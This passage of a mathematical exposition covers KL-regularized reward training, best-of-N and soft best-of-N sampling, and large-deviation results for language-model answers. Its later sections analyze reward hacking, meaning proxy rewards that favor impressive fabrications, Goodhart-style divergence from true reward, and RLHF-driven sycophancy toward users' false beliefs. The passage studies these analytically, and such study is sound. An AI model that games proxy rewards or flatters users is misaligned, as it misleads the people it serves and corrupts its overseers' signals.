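Multiplying its entries along a path gives the path's base probability times exp(λ × total reward). Summing over all m-step paths therefore amounts to multiplying by G m times. When m is large, the largest eigenvalue ρ(λ) of G dominates this product, so

(1/m) log E_p[exp(λ × total reward)] → log ρ(λ).

The function log ρ replaces Λ. Its derivative is the average reward per step, and its Legendre transform is the rate function.

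The rows of G do not add up to 1, so it is not itself a set of transition probabilities. Its eigenvector h repairs this. All entries of h are positive, and Σ_j G_ij h_j = ρh_i, so the numbers

q_ij = G_ij h_j / (ρh_i)

add up to 1 over j. The entry h_j is proportional to the expected value of exp(λ × future reward) for a long answer that continues from state j under the base model. A move therefore becomes more likely if it earns a reward now or leads to a state from which rewards are easy to get.

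For example, let each step of an answer be either on track or off track. The base model stays on track with probability 0.8 and, once off track, gets back on with probability 0.3. A step that ends on track earns a reward of 1 and any other step earns 0, so the base model's average reward is 0.6. With λ = log 3 ≈ 1.10, the eigenvalue is 2.5, and h is 2 for on track and 1 for off track.

| Move | Base probability | Entry of the tilted matrix | New probability |
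|---|---|---|---|
| On track to on track | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| On track to off track | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Off track to on track | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Off track to off track | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

The new chain is on track 94.7% of the time. The rate function at this average is 1.099 × 0.947 − log 2.5 ≈ 0.124 nats per step. If the steps were independent and on track 60% of the time, the same average would have a rate of 0.326. Memory makes the high average much more likely because one return to the track usually brings several rewarded steps. For 50 steps, exp(−m × rate) is about 0.002 with memory and 8 × 10⁻⁸ without it. Even a perfect average of 1 has a rate of only −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223, since an answer that is on track stays there at each step with probability 0.8.

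Sanov's theorem also has a version for chains, in which the histogram counts moves instead of tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use it to write the rate function as the smallest value of

Σ μ_i q_ij log(q_ij/P_ij)

over chains q with average reward c, where μ_i is the share of time that q spends in state i. The minimization has one constraint that independent tokens do not have. In the long run, the chain must arrive at each state as often as it leaves it. The sum is the KL divergence per step, so the curve of smallest divergence against reward is again the rate function. Both papers use their results to show that, for long answers, best-of-N with a suitably growing N approaches the tilted policy per token.

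### Conditioning on the average

As with batches, conditioning on the average makes later steps compensate for earlier ones, while the chain with probabilities q_ij does not keep count.

Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, give conditions under which the difference disappears in the limit of long episodes:

- The average obeys a large-deviation principle.
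- There is a gap between the largest eigenvalue and the rest.
- The rate function is convex.
- The rare average does not come from a short stretch at the beginning or the end.

A finite-state chain that meets Balasundaram and Rameshwar's assumptions satisfies all four conditions for any average reward strictly between the lowest and highest it can sustain.

The conditioned process and the new chain agree in the sense that the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for an episode, divided by the episode's length, tends to zero for almost every episode. Both processes then spend the same share of time in each state and make each move at the same rate, but, as with batches, their fluctuations still differ. Chetrite and Touchette also prove that, among time-independent Markov processes with the required average, the new chain has the smallest KL divergence from the original per unit of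 time. It plays the role that the I-projection played for independent draws.

We can infer little from the limit about episodes that are short compared with the chain's memory. If a model changes its manner of answering with probability 1/10,000 per token, the rate function is convex, but most 1,000-token answers keep one manner from start to finish. Conditioning these answers on a high average reward therefore mainly selects a manner, as it did for a batch with a shared hidden cause.

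The eigenvalue gap determines how long an episode has to be. In the on-track example, the two largest eigenvalues of the tilted matrix are 2.5 and 0.6. Each additional step multiplies the corrections by 0.6/2.5 = 0.24, so about ten steps are enough.

### The two ends of an answer

For an answer of exactly m steps, the optimal probabilities change from step to step. Balasundaram and Rameshwar compute them backwards, starting from a vector of ones at the last step and multiplying by G once for each earlier step. These vectors replace h, and far from the end they become proportional to h. The last step has no future reward, so the policy weighs each move there only by its immediate reward.

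The middle column below shows the probability of getting back on track in the example. The base probability is 0.300. The last column is for a different reward, which gives 1 if the answer's final state is on track and 0 before that.

| Step | Reward at every step | Reward only for the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Second to last | 0.676 | 0.411 |
| Third to last | 0.709 | 0.351 |
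| Fourth to last | 0.717 | 0.325 |
| Far from the end | 0.720 | 0.300 |

The probability that a long answer is on track also changes near its two ends. If the first state follows the base chain's long-run distribution before tilting, it is on track with probability 0.75 after tilting. The probability rises to 0.947 in the middle and falls to 0.90 for the final state. In their earlier paper, Chetrite and Touchette show that, in general, the final state's distribution is the left eigenvector of the tilted operator, and the distribution in the middle is the product of the left and right eigenvectors. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory*, computed the exact distribution for a 250-step episode and found that it matched this product except near the two ends.

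The ends contribute a bounded amount as the answer grows. In the example, the normalizer of an m-step answer is exactly 0.842 × 2.5ᵐ + 0.158 × 0.6ᵐ. For any long answer, its logarithm differs from m log 2.5 by about 0.17 nats, so the difference per step goes to zero as m grows.

If the reward depends only on the final state, and the effect of earlier states fades over time, conditioning changes behavior only near the ends of the episode. Chetrite and Touchette give the example of a particle that moves randomly while a spring-like force pulls it back toward zero, conditioned on being at a distant point aT at the final time T. Nearly all of its unusual motion happens in a short interval before T, whose length does not grow with T, because the force would undo earlier progress toward the target. Without the force, the particle keeps its progress, so the same condition makes it drift steadily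 toward the target from the start.

Many language-model rewards also arrive only at the end, for instance when a verifier checks the final result of a calculation. They can still change the whole answer, because a mistake in the third line usually carries through to the last. Such a task resembles the particle without a restoring force, but it has only one reward, so there is no average over steps to which the theorem could apply.

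### Luck that the policy cannot choose

So far the model has chosen every step, but an agent that calls tools or talks to users chooses only its own actions, and its environment determines the responses. A *trajectory* is the full record of states, actions and responses. Arriojas and colleagues tilt the distribution over whole trajectories by exp(λ × total reward) and find that this changes both the policy and the probabilities of the environment's responses. In trajectories conditioned on a high average reward, the tools work unusually well and the users are unusually easy to please.

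They distinguish this from the problem in which the agent controls only its policy, and leave solving that problem to later work. A one-step example shows that the two problems can have opposite answers. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A gamble gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The base policy chooses each action half the time, and λ = 1.

Conditioning on a high average over many episodes changes the probabilities of both actions and outcomes. The safe action has weight 0.5e ≈ 1.36 and the gamble has weight 0.5 × (0.2e³ + 0.8) ≈ 2.41, so the agent gambles in 64% of the conditioned episodes. A policy cannot change the odds of the gamble, so its KL penalty covers only the choice of action, and its objective uses each action's expected reward. The weights are then 0.5e ≈ 1.36 for the safe action and 0.5e^0.6 ≈ 0.91 for the gamble, so the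 best policy takes the safe action 60% of the time.

| | Base policy | Conditioned episodes | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble chosen | 50% | 63.9% | 40.1% |
| Gambles that pay off | 20% | 83.4% | 20% |
| Average reward | 0.80 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| KL from base episodes (nats) | 0 | 0.634 | 0.020 |

Base-policy episodes with a high average reward are mostly lucky. Of the 0.634 nats in the conditioned episodes, 0.594 come from the gambles paying off more often than their true odds, and only 0.039 from the choice of action.

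Training the model to copy the actions in those episodes would make it worse. With the real odds, gambling 64% of the time gives an average reward of 0.744, less than the untrained policy's 0.80.

The calculation of the best policy values an uncertain outcome at its expected reward, E[r], while conditioning values it at (1/λ) log E[exp(λr)]. The second value is never smaller than E[r], and when λ is small it exceeds E[r] by roughly λ/2 times the variance of r. Conditioning values the gamble at 1.57 and the safe action at 1.

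In a longer episode, the same difference appears at every point where the environment responds. Let V(s) be the best value of the training objective from state s onward. When an action's result is uncertain, the best policy uses the average of V over the possible next states. Arriojas and colleagues' recursion for conditioned trajectories instead uses the logarithm of the average of exp(λV), divided by λ. By Jensen's inequality, the two are equal only if V is the same for all possible next states.

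Several cases follow from this:

- If the environment is deterministic, conditioning leaves its responses unchanged and gives the best policy. Arriojas and colleagues' test mazes, where each action moves the agent in a fixed direction, are of this kind.
- An ordinary answer with a reward fixed by the text also has no outside chance. The model samples every token, and the only effect of a token is to extend the text. All the randomness belongs to the policy.
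- In an episode with tools, the two accounts still agree about any action after which nothing is left to chance, such as a final answer written once all the search results are in and scored by a fixed rule. They can disagree about whether to run a risky search in the first place.
- A grader can be a source of luck too. Take two answers that the base model gives equally often. One always scores 1, and the other scores 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best policy keeps them equally common, but at λ = 1 conditioning on the recorded scores gives the erratic answer 61% of the time.

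The conditioning account holds again, but only if the total luck is subtracted from the total reward. The luck in a response is the V of the state it leads to minus the average V over all possible responses, and the luck in a random reward is the reward minus its average. Tilting the base trajectories by this adjusted reward gives exactly the trajectories of the best policy and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the example, a winning gamble has luck 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 and a losing one has luck −0.6, so the adjusted reward is 0.6 either way.

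The best policy is therefore the base policy conditioned on a high average of luck-adjusted reward. But V depends on λ and on the base policy, so for a long episode we have to solve the control problem before we know which event to condition on. Selecting the episodes with the highest scores does not condition on that event.

### Rewards and memory in real answers

Yang and colleagues call their assumptions strong, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar say that independent tokens are not representative of practical language models. The numerical checks in both papers use artificial distributions rather than text, so they do not show how well either theory fits real answers.

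Some rewards are additive. As examples, Balasundaram and Rameshwar mention repetition penalties and methods that steer an attribute of the text token by token. But most training runs use learned reward models or verifiers, which score only the answer as a whole.

The difference affects what training does to the individual steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, the base model gets each step right independently with probability 0.9, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. The base model succeeds 12% of the time. At λ = 2, the tilted policy succeeds 51% of the time, and its failures have the same distribution as the base model's, with 2.3 wrong steps on average. After a mistake, the policy can no longer get the reward, so it gets each remaining step right with probability 0.9, as the base model does.

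An additive reward that led to the same success rate would raise the probability of getting each step right to about 0.966, regardless of the earlier steps. Failed episodes would contain only 1.4 wrong steps on average. The tilted policy is the exact optimum in both cases, but it is a product of tilted steps only when the reward is additive.

Short memory is harder to judge. Any model with a limited context window is formally a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states. As long as an answer fits in the window, the state includes everything written so far, so the chain never visits the same state twice and we can't use the theorem about long chains to draw conclusions about the answer.

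The theory could still be a good approximation if the influence of earlier tokens faded quickly, a case Balasundaram and Rameshwar leave to future work. Quick fading is plausible for features such as word choice or sentence length, but much less so for an argument whose conclusion depends on its first line.

Long agent episodes may be a better fit, because an agent that handles hundreds of separate requests in one session collects a reward for each, and one request may have little effect on the next. But much of the reward also depends on tools and users, so a high average would partly reflect luck.

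## One high-scoring answer compared with a high average

Descriptions of reward training as conditioning a model on high reward can refer to four different operations:

- keeping a single answer only if its reward passes a threshold
- requiring a high average over many answers
- giving a single answer a random test that high-reward answers pass more often
- drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is *best-of-N*

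In the limit of large batches, and if best-of-N breaks ties at random, each operation multiplies the base model's probability of an answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. Answers with the same reward therefore keep their odds, and the operations differ only in how much probability each reward level gets. Here they are in the three-answer example, with settings that give roughly the same mean reward:

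| Operation | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1, 2 | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer must score at least 1 | 0, 0.833, 0.167 | 1.167 | 1.204 |
| A large batch must average at least 1.167 | 0.221, 0.391, 0.388 | 1.167 | 0.715 |
| Random test, passed in proportion to exp(1.60r) | 0.221, 0.391, 0.388 | 1.167 | 0.715 |
| Best of 6 | 0.118, 0.617, 0.265 | 1.147 | 0.790 |

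### A threshold for a single answer

The base model gives reward 0 in 70% of its answers and at least 1 in the other 30%, so requiring a reward of at least 1 takes −log 0.30 ≈ 1.204 nats of KL divergence. The tilted policy reaches the same mean as the thresholded model with only 0.715 nats, because an average allows low-scoring answers as long as others make up for them. It still gives reward 0 in 22% of its answers, but it gives reward 2 more than twice as often as the thresholded model does.

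The same difference appears in batches of n answers. The probability that every answer scores at least 1 is 0.3ⁿ, while the probability that the answers average at least 1.167 falls more slowly, as 0.489ⁿ. A large batch with this average almost certainly includes some answers with reward 0.

Threshold conditioning is optimal for a stricter requirement. Suppose a base-model answer passes the threshold with probability a, and q is any policy whose answers always pass. Then

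KL(q||p) = −log a + KL(q || p conditioned on passing).

The conditioned base model is therefore the policy closest to p among those whose answers always pass. Like the tilted policy, it is an I-projection, but onto a smaller set.

For pass/fail rewards, conditioning one answer on success gives the limit of the tilted policy as λ goes to infinity. If the base model succeeds with probability a, the tilted policy succeeds with probability ae^λ/(1 − a + ae^λ), which tends to 1, and the correct answers keep their relative odds at every λ. When a is 10%, a 99% success rate requires λ ≈ 6.8 and a KL divergence of 2.225 nats from the base model, while 99.9% requires λ ≈ 9.1 and 2.292 nats. The divergence tends to 2.303 nats in the limit. Conditioning a batch on an average reward of 1 leads to the same limit, because every answer in the batch must then succeed.

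Shrinking the penalty β toward zero differs from removing it, because without a penalty the objective no longer favors the conditioned base model over other distributions of correct answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* limits the equivalence with a tilted target to training that includes the KL penalty, which some training on verifiable rewards does not. It adds that sampling from the current policy still biases training toward solutions with a low KL divergence.

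The random test is Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, which treats exp(λr) as the likelihood of evidence. They point out that some preferences are all-or-nothing, such as a ban on curse words. For these, the likelihood is 1 or 0, and the posterior is the base model restricted to answers that meet the threshold.

### Can training break correlations that conditioning keeps?

Commenters debated this at length under Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). One of them, davidad, argued that filtering a model's answers is safer than training on the same ratings. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In ordinary text, the features that impress raters tend to occur alongside the qualities they are looking for, such as consistency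 with known facts. Davidad argued that filtering preserves some of this correlation, while training pushes the model to break it.

Buck replied that training with a KL penalty leads to the base distribution times an exponential factor, which should not generally cause worse problems than best-of-N. This is correct for the exact optimum, where the same share of answers with a given rating are true under the tilted policy as under the base model. Filtering also preserves this share.

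Parameter updates can still miss that optimum. Erik Jenner gave an example with two positively correlated Gaussian variables, X and Y. If one draws 1,000 pairs and keeps the pair with the highest X, its Y is usually high too. But shifting the mean of X alone also produces high values of X, and it leaves Y unchanged.

The KL penalty discourages such a shift. Suppose an answer's rating and truthfulness each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model, with a correlation of 0.5. Tilting toward higher ratings with λ = 3 raises the mean rating to 3 and mean truthfulness to 1.5, at a divergence of 4.5 nats. Raising the mean rating to 3 without changing truthfulness gives a divergence of 6 nats, so a model that can make either change achieves a higher objective value by keeping the correlation. If the model can only shift the ratings, the best mean rating at the same penalty strength is 2.25,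 and mean truthfulness stays at 0.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a larger example of such a restriction. A model mixes three submodules, which aim at answers that are true and persuasive, only true, or only persuasive. Training for persuasiveness adjusts the mixing weights, which add up to 1. If the submodule that aims only at persuasiveness is the most persuasive, it ends up with all the weight and the model loses its truthfulness. Conditioning the original mixture on a high persuasiveness score would instead raise its expected truthfulness.

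Marks noted that the trained model in this example cannot represent the tilted policy. Paul Christiano replied that, with a KL penalty, such a capability limit is the only way to get the mismatch. Both were uneasy about modeling capabilities as competing for a fixed total weight. Christiano thought this assumption leads directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning trades truth for persuasion. Marks also doubted that the example has much to do with failures in real RLHF, because it does not carry over to best-of-N.

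Buck later made a narrower claim, that one needs to know how ratings and true quality are jointly distributed before deciding which method does more harm at a given mean rating. The three-answer example bears this out. The table gives the share of true answers under two policies with the same mean reward of 1.167:

| Share true at rewards 0, 1, 2 | Threshold on one answer | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
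| 20%, 50%, 80% | 55% | 55% |
| 20%, 50%, 20% | 45% | 32% |
| 20%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 51% |

If the probability that an answer is true rises linearly with its reward, a policy's accuracy depends only on its mean reward. The threshold policy does better if the highest-scoring answers are often false, and the tilted policy does better if they are unusually reliable.

The commenter LawrenceC gave a more extreme case. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. If all the sentences are equally likely under the base model, conditioning on a reward above 99 picks the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 draws, but a tilt of λ ≈ 0.00014 makes it half of the output. That tilt raises the mean reward of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to 50.1.

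Conditioning on a reward threshold produces a *quantilizer*, a policy that samples from the top fraction of the base distribution. LawrenceC pointed to a 2015 theorem by Taylor that a quantilizer using the top 1/t has the highest expected reward among policies that make no answer more than t times as likely as the base model does. In the three-answer example, requiring a reward of at least 1 makes the remaining answers 3.3 times as likely. The tilted policy with the same mean makes the best answers 7.8 times as likely, although its average log-ratio is smaller.

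*Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* defends another form of conditioning, in which developers put each text's human rating in front of it, train a model to predict the rated texts, and then prompt the model with a high rating. The post argues that this keeps answers more varied than RLHF with a small KL penalty does, and that developers can request a good but ordinary rating, which leaves less room to exploit raters. Both advantages depend on the rating requested. If the reward has a maximum, requesting it gives the same distribution as letting λ go to infinity, and the post warns that more extreme ratings bring more exploitation.

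The strength of selection also matters in practice. LawrenceC observed that reinforcement learning often finds sentences more than 30 nats away from the base model, while best-of-N would need about 10¹³ draws to get that far. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer partly because nobody filters that strongly. The exact optimum settles the dispute about what the training objective favors, but a particular network may not come close to that optimum.

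### Best-of-N

Let F(r) be the probability that a base-model answer has a reward of at most r. The best of N independent answers has a reward of at most r only if all N do, which has probability F(r)ᴺ. If the rewards are continuous, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of an answer with reward r by N F(r)ᴺ⁻¹. This factor depends on the answer's rank among base-model answers, while the tilted policy's factor depends on the size of the reward. Changing the highest reward in the example from 2 to 10 would therefore change every tilted policy with λ > 0 but not best-of-N.

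For continuous rewards, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N, whatever their distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) recounts that researchers first treated this formula as exact for language models and later proved that it is only an upper bound. In the three-answer example, ties bring the divergence below it:

| N | Mean reward | KL of best-of-N (nats) | Smallest KL for that mean | log N − (N − 1)/N |
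|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 1.373 | 1.216 | 1.083 | 1.403 |
| 50 | 1.923 | 2.601 | 2.597 | 2.932 |

The gap between the third and fourth columns is best-of-N's divergence from the tilted policy with the same mean, by the Pythagorean identity. The gap is 0.133 nats at N = 10 and 0.003 at N = 50, when both policies almost always give the best answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows a similar pattern for three answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, where best-of-N stays visibly off the optimal curve until N is about 50.

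For Gaussian rewards, which have no maximum, the gap instead grows with N, from 0.22 nats at N = 10 to 0.47 at N = 100 and 0.66 at N = 1,000. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the base model, the standard deviation is about 0.43 for the highest of 100 sampled rewards and still 1 for the tilted policy's reward.

With pass/fail rewards, best-of-N is exactly a tilted policy, because there are only two reward levels and any split of probability between them corresponds to some λ. If the base model succeeds 10% of the time, best-of-4 succeeds 34.4% of the time, which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.55.

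### Best-of-N for long answers

Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-N approaches the tilted policy in a particular sense as answers get longer. Their setting is the one with independent tokens and additive rewards. For an answer of m tokens, they let N = exp(mδ) and compare best-of-N with the tilted policy that has a KL budget of δ nats per token. As m grows with δ fixed,

(1/m) KL(best-of-N || q_λ) → 0.

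The best of N draws typically reaches a level that a single draw reaches with probability about 1/N. By Cramér's theorem, an answer of m tokens has an average reward of at least c per token with probability about exp(−mI(c)), where I is the rate function. The best of exp(mδ) answers therefore has an average reward close to the c at which I(c) = δ. This c is also the mean reward of the tilted token distribution whose KL divergence from the base distribution is δ nats per token. By the Gibbs conditioning principle, an answer with that average has token frequencies close to the tilted distribution.

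This gives a statement about KL divergence because best-of-N is at most log N = mδ nats from the base model, which is within the tilted policy's budget. The divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy is therefore at most λ times its shortfall in total reward relative to that policy, and the shortfall divided by m tends to zero.

The total divergence need not vanish, although the paper's introduction calls it "vanishingly small". For continuous or finely spaced rewards, the Bahadur–Rao prefactor suggests that it grows like ½ log m. In the paper's example with three tokens and δ = 0.11, it is roughly 1 nat for 100 tokens and 3 nats for 10,000. The spread of the best total reward stays bounded as m grows, whereas the standard deviation of the tilted policy's total is proportional to √m. One could therefore tell the two apart by their total rewards even when their individual tokens look alike.

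The tokens of a best-of-N answer are not independent either. Yang and colleagues work out the case of two tokens and N = 2. Each token is the highest-reward one with probability 0.334. If the tokens were independent, both would be the highest-reward one with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078.

They also conjecture that unusual average rewards under best-of-N have the same rate function as under the tilted policy. This cannot hold for low averages. The best answer's average reward is no more than the base mean only if the same is true of all N answers, which has probability about 2⁻ᴺ. Since N is exponential in m, this probability shrinks much faster than under the tilted policy, where it is only exponentially small in m.

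Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem in 2026 to tokens that follow a Markov chain, with rewards that add up over the chain's transitions. They bound the divergence per token by a sum that tends to δ − λc + log ρ(λ), where ρ(λ) is the largest eigenvalue of the tilted matrix. This limit is zero because c is the average reward at which the rate function, λc − log ρ(λ), equals δ.

The required number of draws quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In the on-track example from the previous section, the rate is about 0.124 nats per step, so matching the tilted average takes about 500 draws for 50 steps and 65 billion for 200. If each token's reward is available as the model writes, choosing token by token takes far fewer draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, for independent pass/fail tokens, the number of draws per token does not depend on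 the answer's length. Raising the success rate per token from 10% to at least 50% takes seven draws per token, while doing the same by selecting whole 100-token answers would take on the order of 10²² draws.

### When one draw is enough for equality

For short answers, the match depends on the reward distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found the exact condition for continuous rewards on a single draw. Best-of-N equals the tilted policy if and only if, for some λ > 0 and some maximum reward b,

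F(r) = exp(λ(r − b)/(N − 1)) for r ≤ b.

The condition is that the shortfall from the maximum, b − r, has an exponential distribution with mean (N − 1)/λ. It follows from comparing the factors N F(r)ᴺ⁻¹ and exp(λr)/Z. If the mean shortfall is s, best-of-N equals the tilted policy with λ = (N − 1)/s for every N, so it stays on the KL-reward curve. A Gaussian reward has no maximum, so it cannot satisfy the condition.

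They also studied a discrete version with d equally likely answers, whose rewards follow the same logarithmic pattern. For N of at least 4, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy is approximately N/[8(N − 2)d²]. With N = 10 and d = 100, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Discreteness therefore makes little difference for this special reward, but the result doesn't cover rewards with other distributions.

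Yang and colleagues simulated best-of-N with randomly generated base models and rewards. With over 1,000 possible answers, its divergence from the tilted policy was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. For ten-token answers in their three-token example, even best-of-3 had an average token histogram close to the tilted distribution.

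But the close match may partly reflect how the random rewards were generated. Yang and colleagues define the reward as the logarithm of a probability. If they generated these probabilities by normalizing uniform random numbers, the rewards would nearly satisfy the exponential-shortfall condition when there are many answers.

### Sampling the tilted policy with soft best-of-N

A small change to best-of-N makes it approach the tilted policy for any reward distribution on finitely many answers. *Soft best-of-N* draws N answers from the base model and keeps one at random, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(λr). With λ = 0 it samples the base model, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes best-of-N. For fixed λ, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

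KL(q_λ || soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N),

where V is the variance of exp(λr) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, and the paper shows that this rate is the best possible in general.

In the three-answer example at λ = 1.32, V is about 1.57, so the error is at most 0.146 nats with 10 draws and 0.016 with 100. A stronger tilt increases V and requires more draws. Longer answers can increase V much more. If an answer consists of ten independent parts, each with this reward distribution and tilt, V is about 12,000, and the bound guarantees a small error only when N is much larger than V.

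## Imperfect and heavy-tailed rewards

Developers usually train on a *proxy reward* r, such as the score from a learned reward model, because the *true reward* v, the quality they care about, is impractical to measure on every answer. The tilted policy is then the base model conditioned on a high average of r. The effect on v depends on which of the base model's answers earn high proxy scores. In the worst case, the average of r can rise without limit while the average of v stays at its base-model level.

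### From proxy reward to true reward

Let m(s) be the average true reward of base-model answers with proxy reward s. Since tilting keeps the odds between answers with the same reward, these averages are the same under every tilted policy, and the expected true reward is

E_{q_λ}[v] = Σ q_λ(r = s) m(s),

where the sum runs over the proxy levels s.

To see how this changes with λ, write it as the ratio of E_p[v exp(λr)] to E_p[exp(λr)] and differentiate. The quotient rule gives

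d/dλ E_{q_λ}[v] = E_{q_λ}[vr] − E_{q_λ}[v] E_{q_λ}[r] = Cov_{q_λ}(v, r).

More tilting raises the mean true reward exactly when the true reward v and the proxy reward r have a positive covariance among the policy's current answers. If v = r, the covariance is the variance, as before. The mean proxy reward rises at the rate Var_{q_λ}(r), so a small increase in it changes the mean true reward by Cov_{q_λ}(v, r)/Var_{q_λ}(r) times as much. This ratio is the slope of the least-squares line fitted to v against r for answers from q_λ.

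The covariance formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues give for the gain in r also covers the whole change in v:

E_{q_λ}[v] − E_p[v] = Cov_p(v, exp(λr)/Z).

Here v can be any measurable property of the answers, not only a reward.

### Errors independent of the true reward

Write r = v + e, where e is the error. Suppose v and e are independent under the base model and both Gaussian, with variances σ_v² and σ_e². The factor exp(λr) is the product of exp(λv) and exp(λe), so it tilts the two separately. The mean of v rises by λσ_v² and the mean of e by λσ_e². The true reward therefore gets the share

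σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

of the proxy's gain, at every λ.

If both variances are 1, the share is one half. At β = 1, the proxy gains 2, the true reward v gains 1, and the KL divergence is 1 nat. Optimizing v itself at β = 1 would also raise v by 1, but with a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats. At a fixed β, an independent error therefore increases the KL divergence without changing the gain in true reward. At a fixed KL divergence, it multiplies that gain by the square root of the share, or 0.71 here.

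The factorization doesn't require v and e to be Gaussian. Whenever they are independent and the tilted policy exists, v has the distribution it would have if developers had optimized v directly with the same β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) concludes that if v and e are independent and light-tailed and v has no upper limit, the true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero. This conclusion requires exp(λr) to have a finite expectation for every λ, but light tails guarantee that only for small λ.

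Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward v, which is Gaussian with variance 1, and an independent error e, which is exponential with mean 1. The tilted policy exists only for λ < 1. At λ = 0.9, the mean true reward has risen by 0.9, the mean error has grown from 1 to 10, and the KL divergence from the base policy is 7.1 nats. At λ = 0.99, the mean true reward has risen by 0.99, the mean error is 100, and the divergence is 95 nats. As λ approaches 1, the mean proxy reward grows without limit, but the gain in true reward stays below 1.

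### When more tilting does harm

Independence is a strong assumption, but it can't be replaced with the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward v is a standard Gaussian and the proxy r equals v, except when v lies between −1 and 1, where r is v plus Gaussian noise with variance 4. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy answers, whose true reward is at most 1. They state that the true reward tends to 0 as one conditions on higher proxy scores. It does stop growing, but it tends to 1, because noisy answers with v near 1 need the least added noise to reach a high score.

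Here the true reward levels off. It would fall only if its covariance with the proxy reward became negative. Suppose that in the three-answer example, answers with proxy reward 0 are plainly wrong, those with 1 are correct, and those with 2 are impressive fabrications. Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability of a correct answer. The covariance is then that probability times (1 − c), where c is the mean proxy reward, so it becomes negative when c exceeds 1.

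| Tilt strength λ | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.389 | 0.073 |
| 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.350 | −0.135 |
| 2.64 | 1.65 | 0.250 | −0.163 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 0.033 | −0.031 |

At λ = 2.64, the tilt has reversed the probabilities of the three levels, to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The mean proxy reward is nearly five times the base model's, but the share of correct answers has returned to its base-model value.

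*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) calls this rise and fall "reward hacking" and lists three other possible shapes: a steady rise, a steady fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Under tilting, the first small step helps if v and r covary positively in the base model. The last steps help if the top-scoring answers are truly better than those just below them.

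The mean true reward can turn more than once as λ grows, although they also state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded v. Their claim holds if m(s) rises to a single peak and then falls, but not in general. Suppose there are four proxy levels, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 and base probabilities of about 0.9, 0.099, 0.001 and 0.000001. As λ grows, the mean true reward rises from 0.10 to 0.62, falls to 0.38, and then rises toward 1. A developer who stops at the first decline would miss the second rise, although reaching it takes a very strong tilt.

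Given a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, one can search for the λ at which the covariance is zero. Khalaf and colleagues built such a method for best-of-N and soft best-of-N. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With only the top 5% corrupted, soft best-of-N at the tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onward. In a second test, they trained small proxy models on noisy preference labels. For some of these proxies, any tilting lowered the true reward, so the best λ was 0.

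### Sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance formula to this behavior. Let a be the share of base-model answers to a prompt that agree with the false belief, and let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of exp(λr) over agreeing and correcting answers. Tilting changes the share of agreeing answers by

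a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

Agreement therefore increases exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. For a slight tilt, comparing the mean rewards of the two groups is enough. Because of the factor a(1 − a), a slight tilt also has little effect on agreement when the base model almost always corrects the user on a prompt.

When the tilt is stronger, rare high scores can make the policy favor a type of answer with a lower mean reward. Suppose half of the base model's answers agree with the user and half correct the user. The corrections all score 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, so their mean is only 0.05. The share of agreeing answers falls to 40% at λ = 0.5 and is 48% at λ = 1. At λ = 2 it reaches 97%, which comparing the mean rewards would not have predicted.

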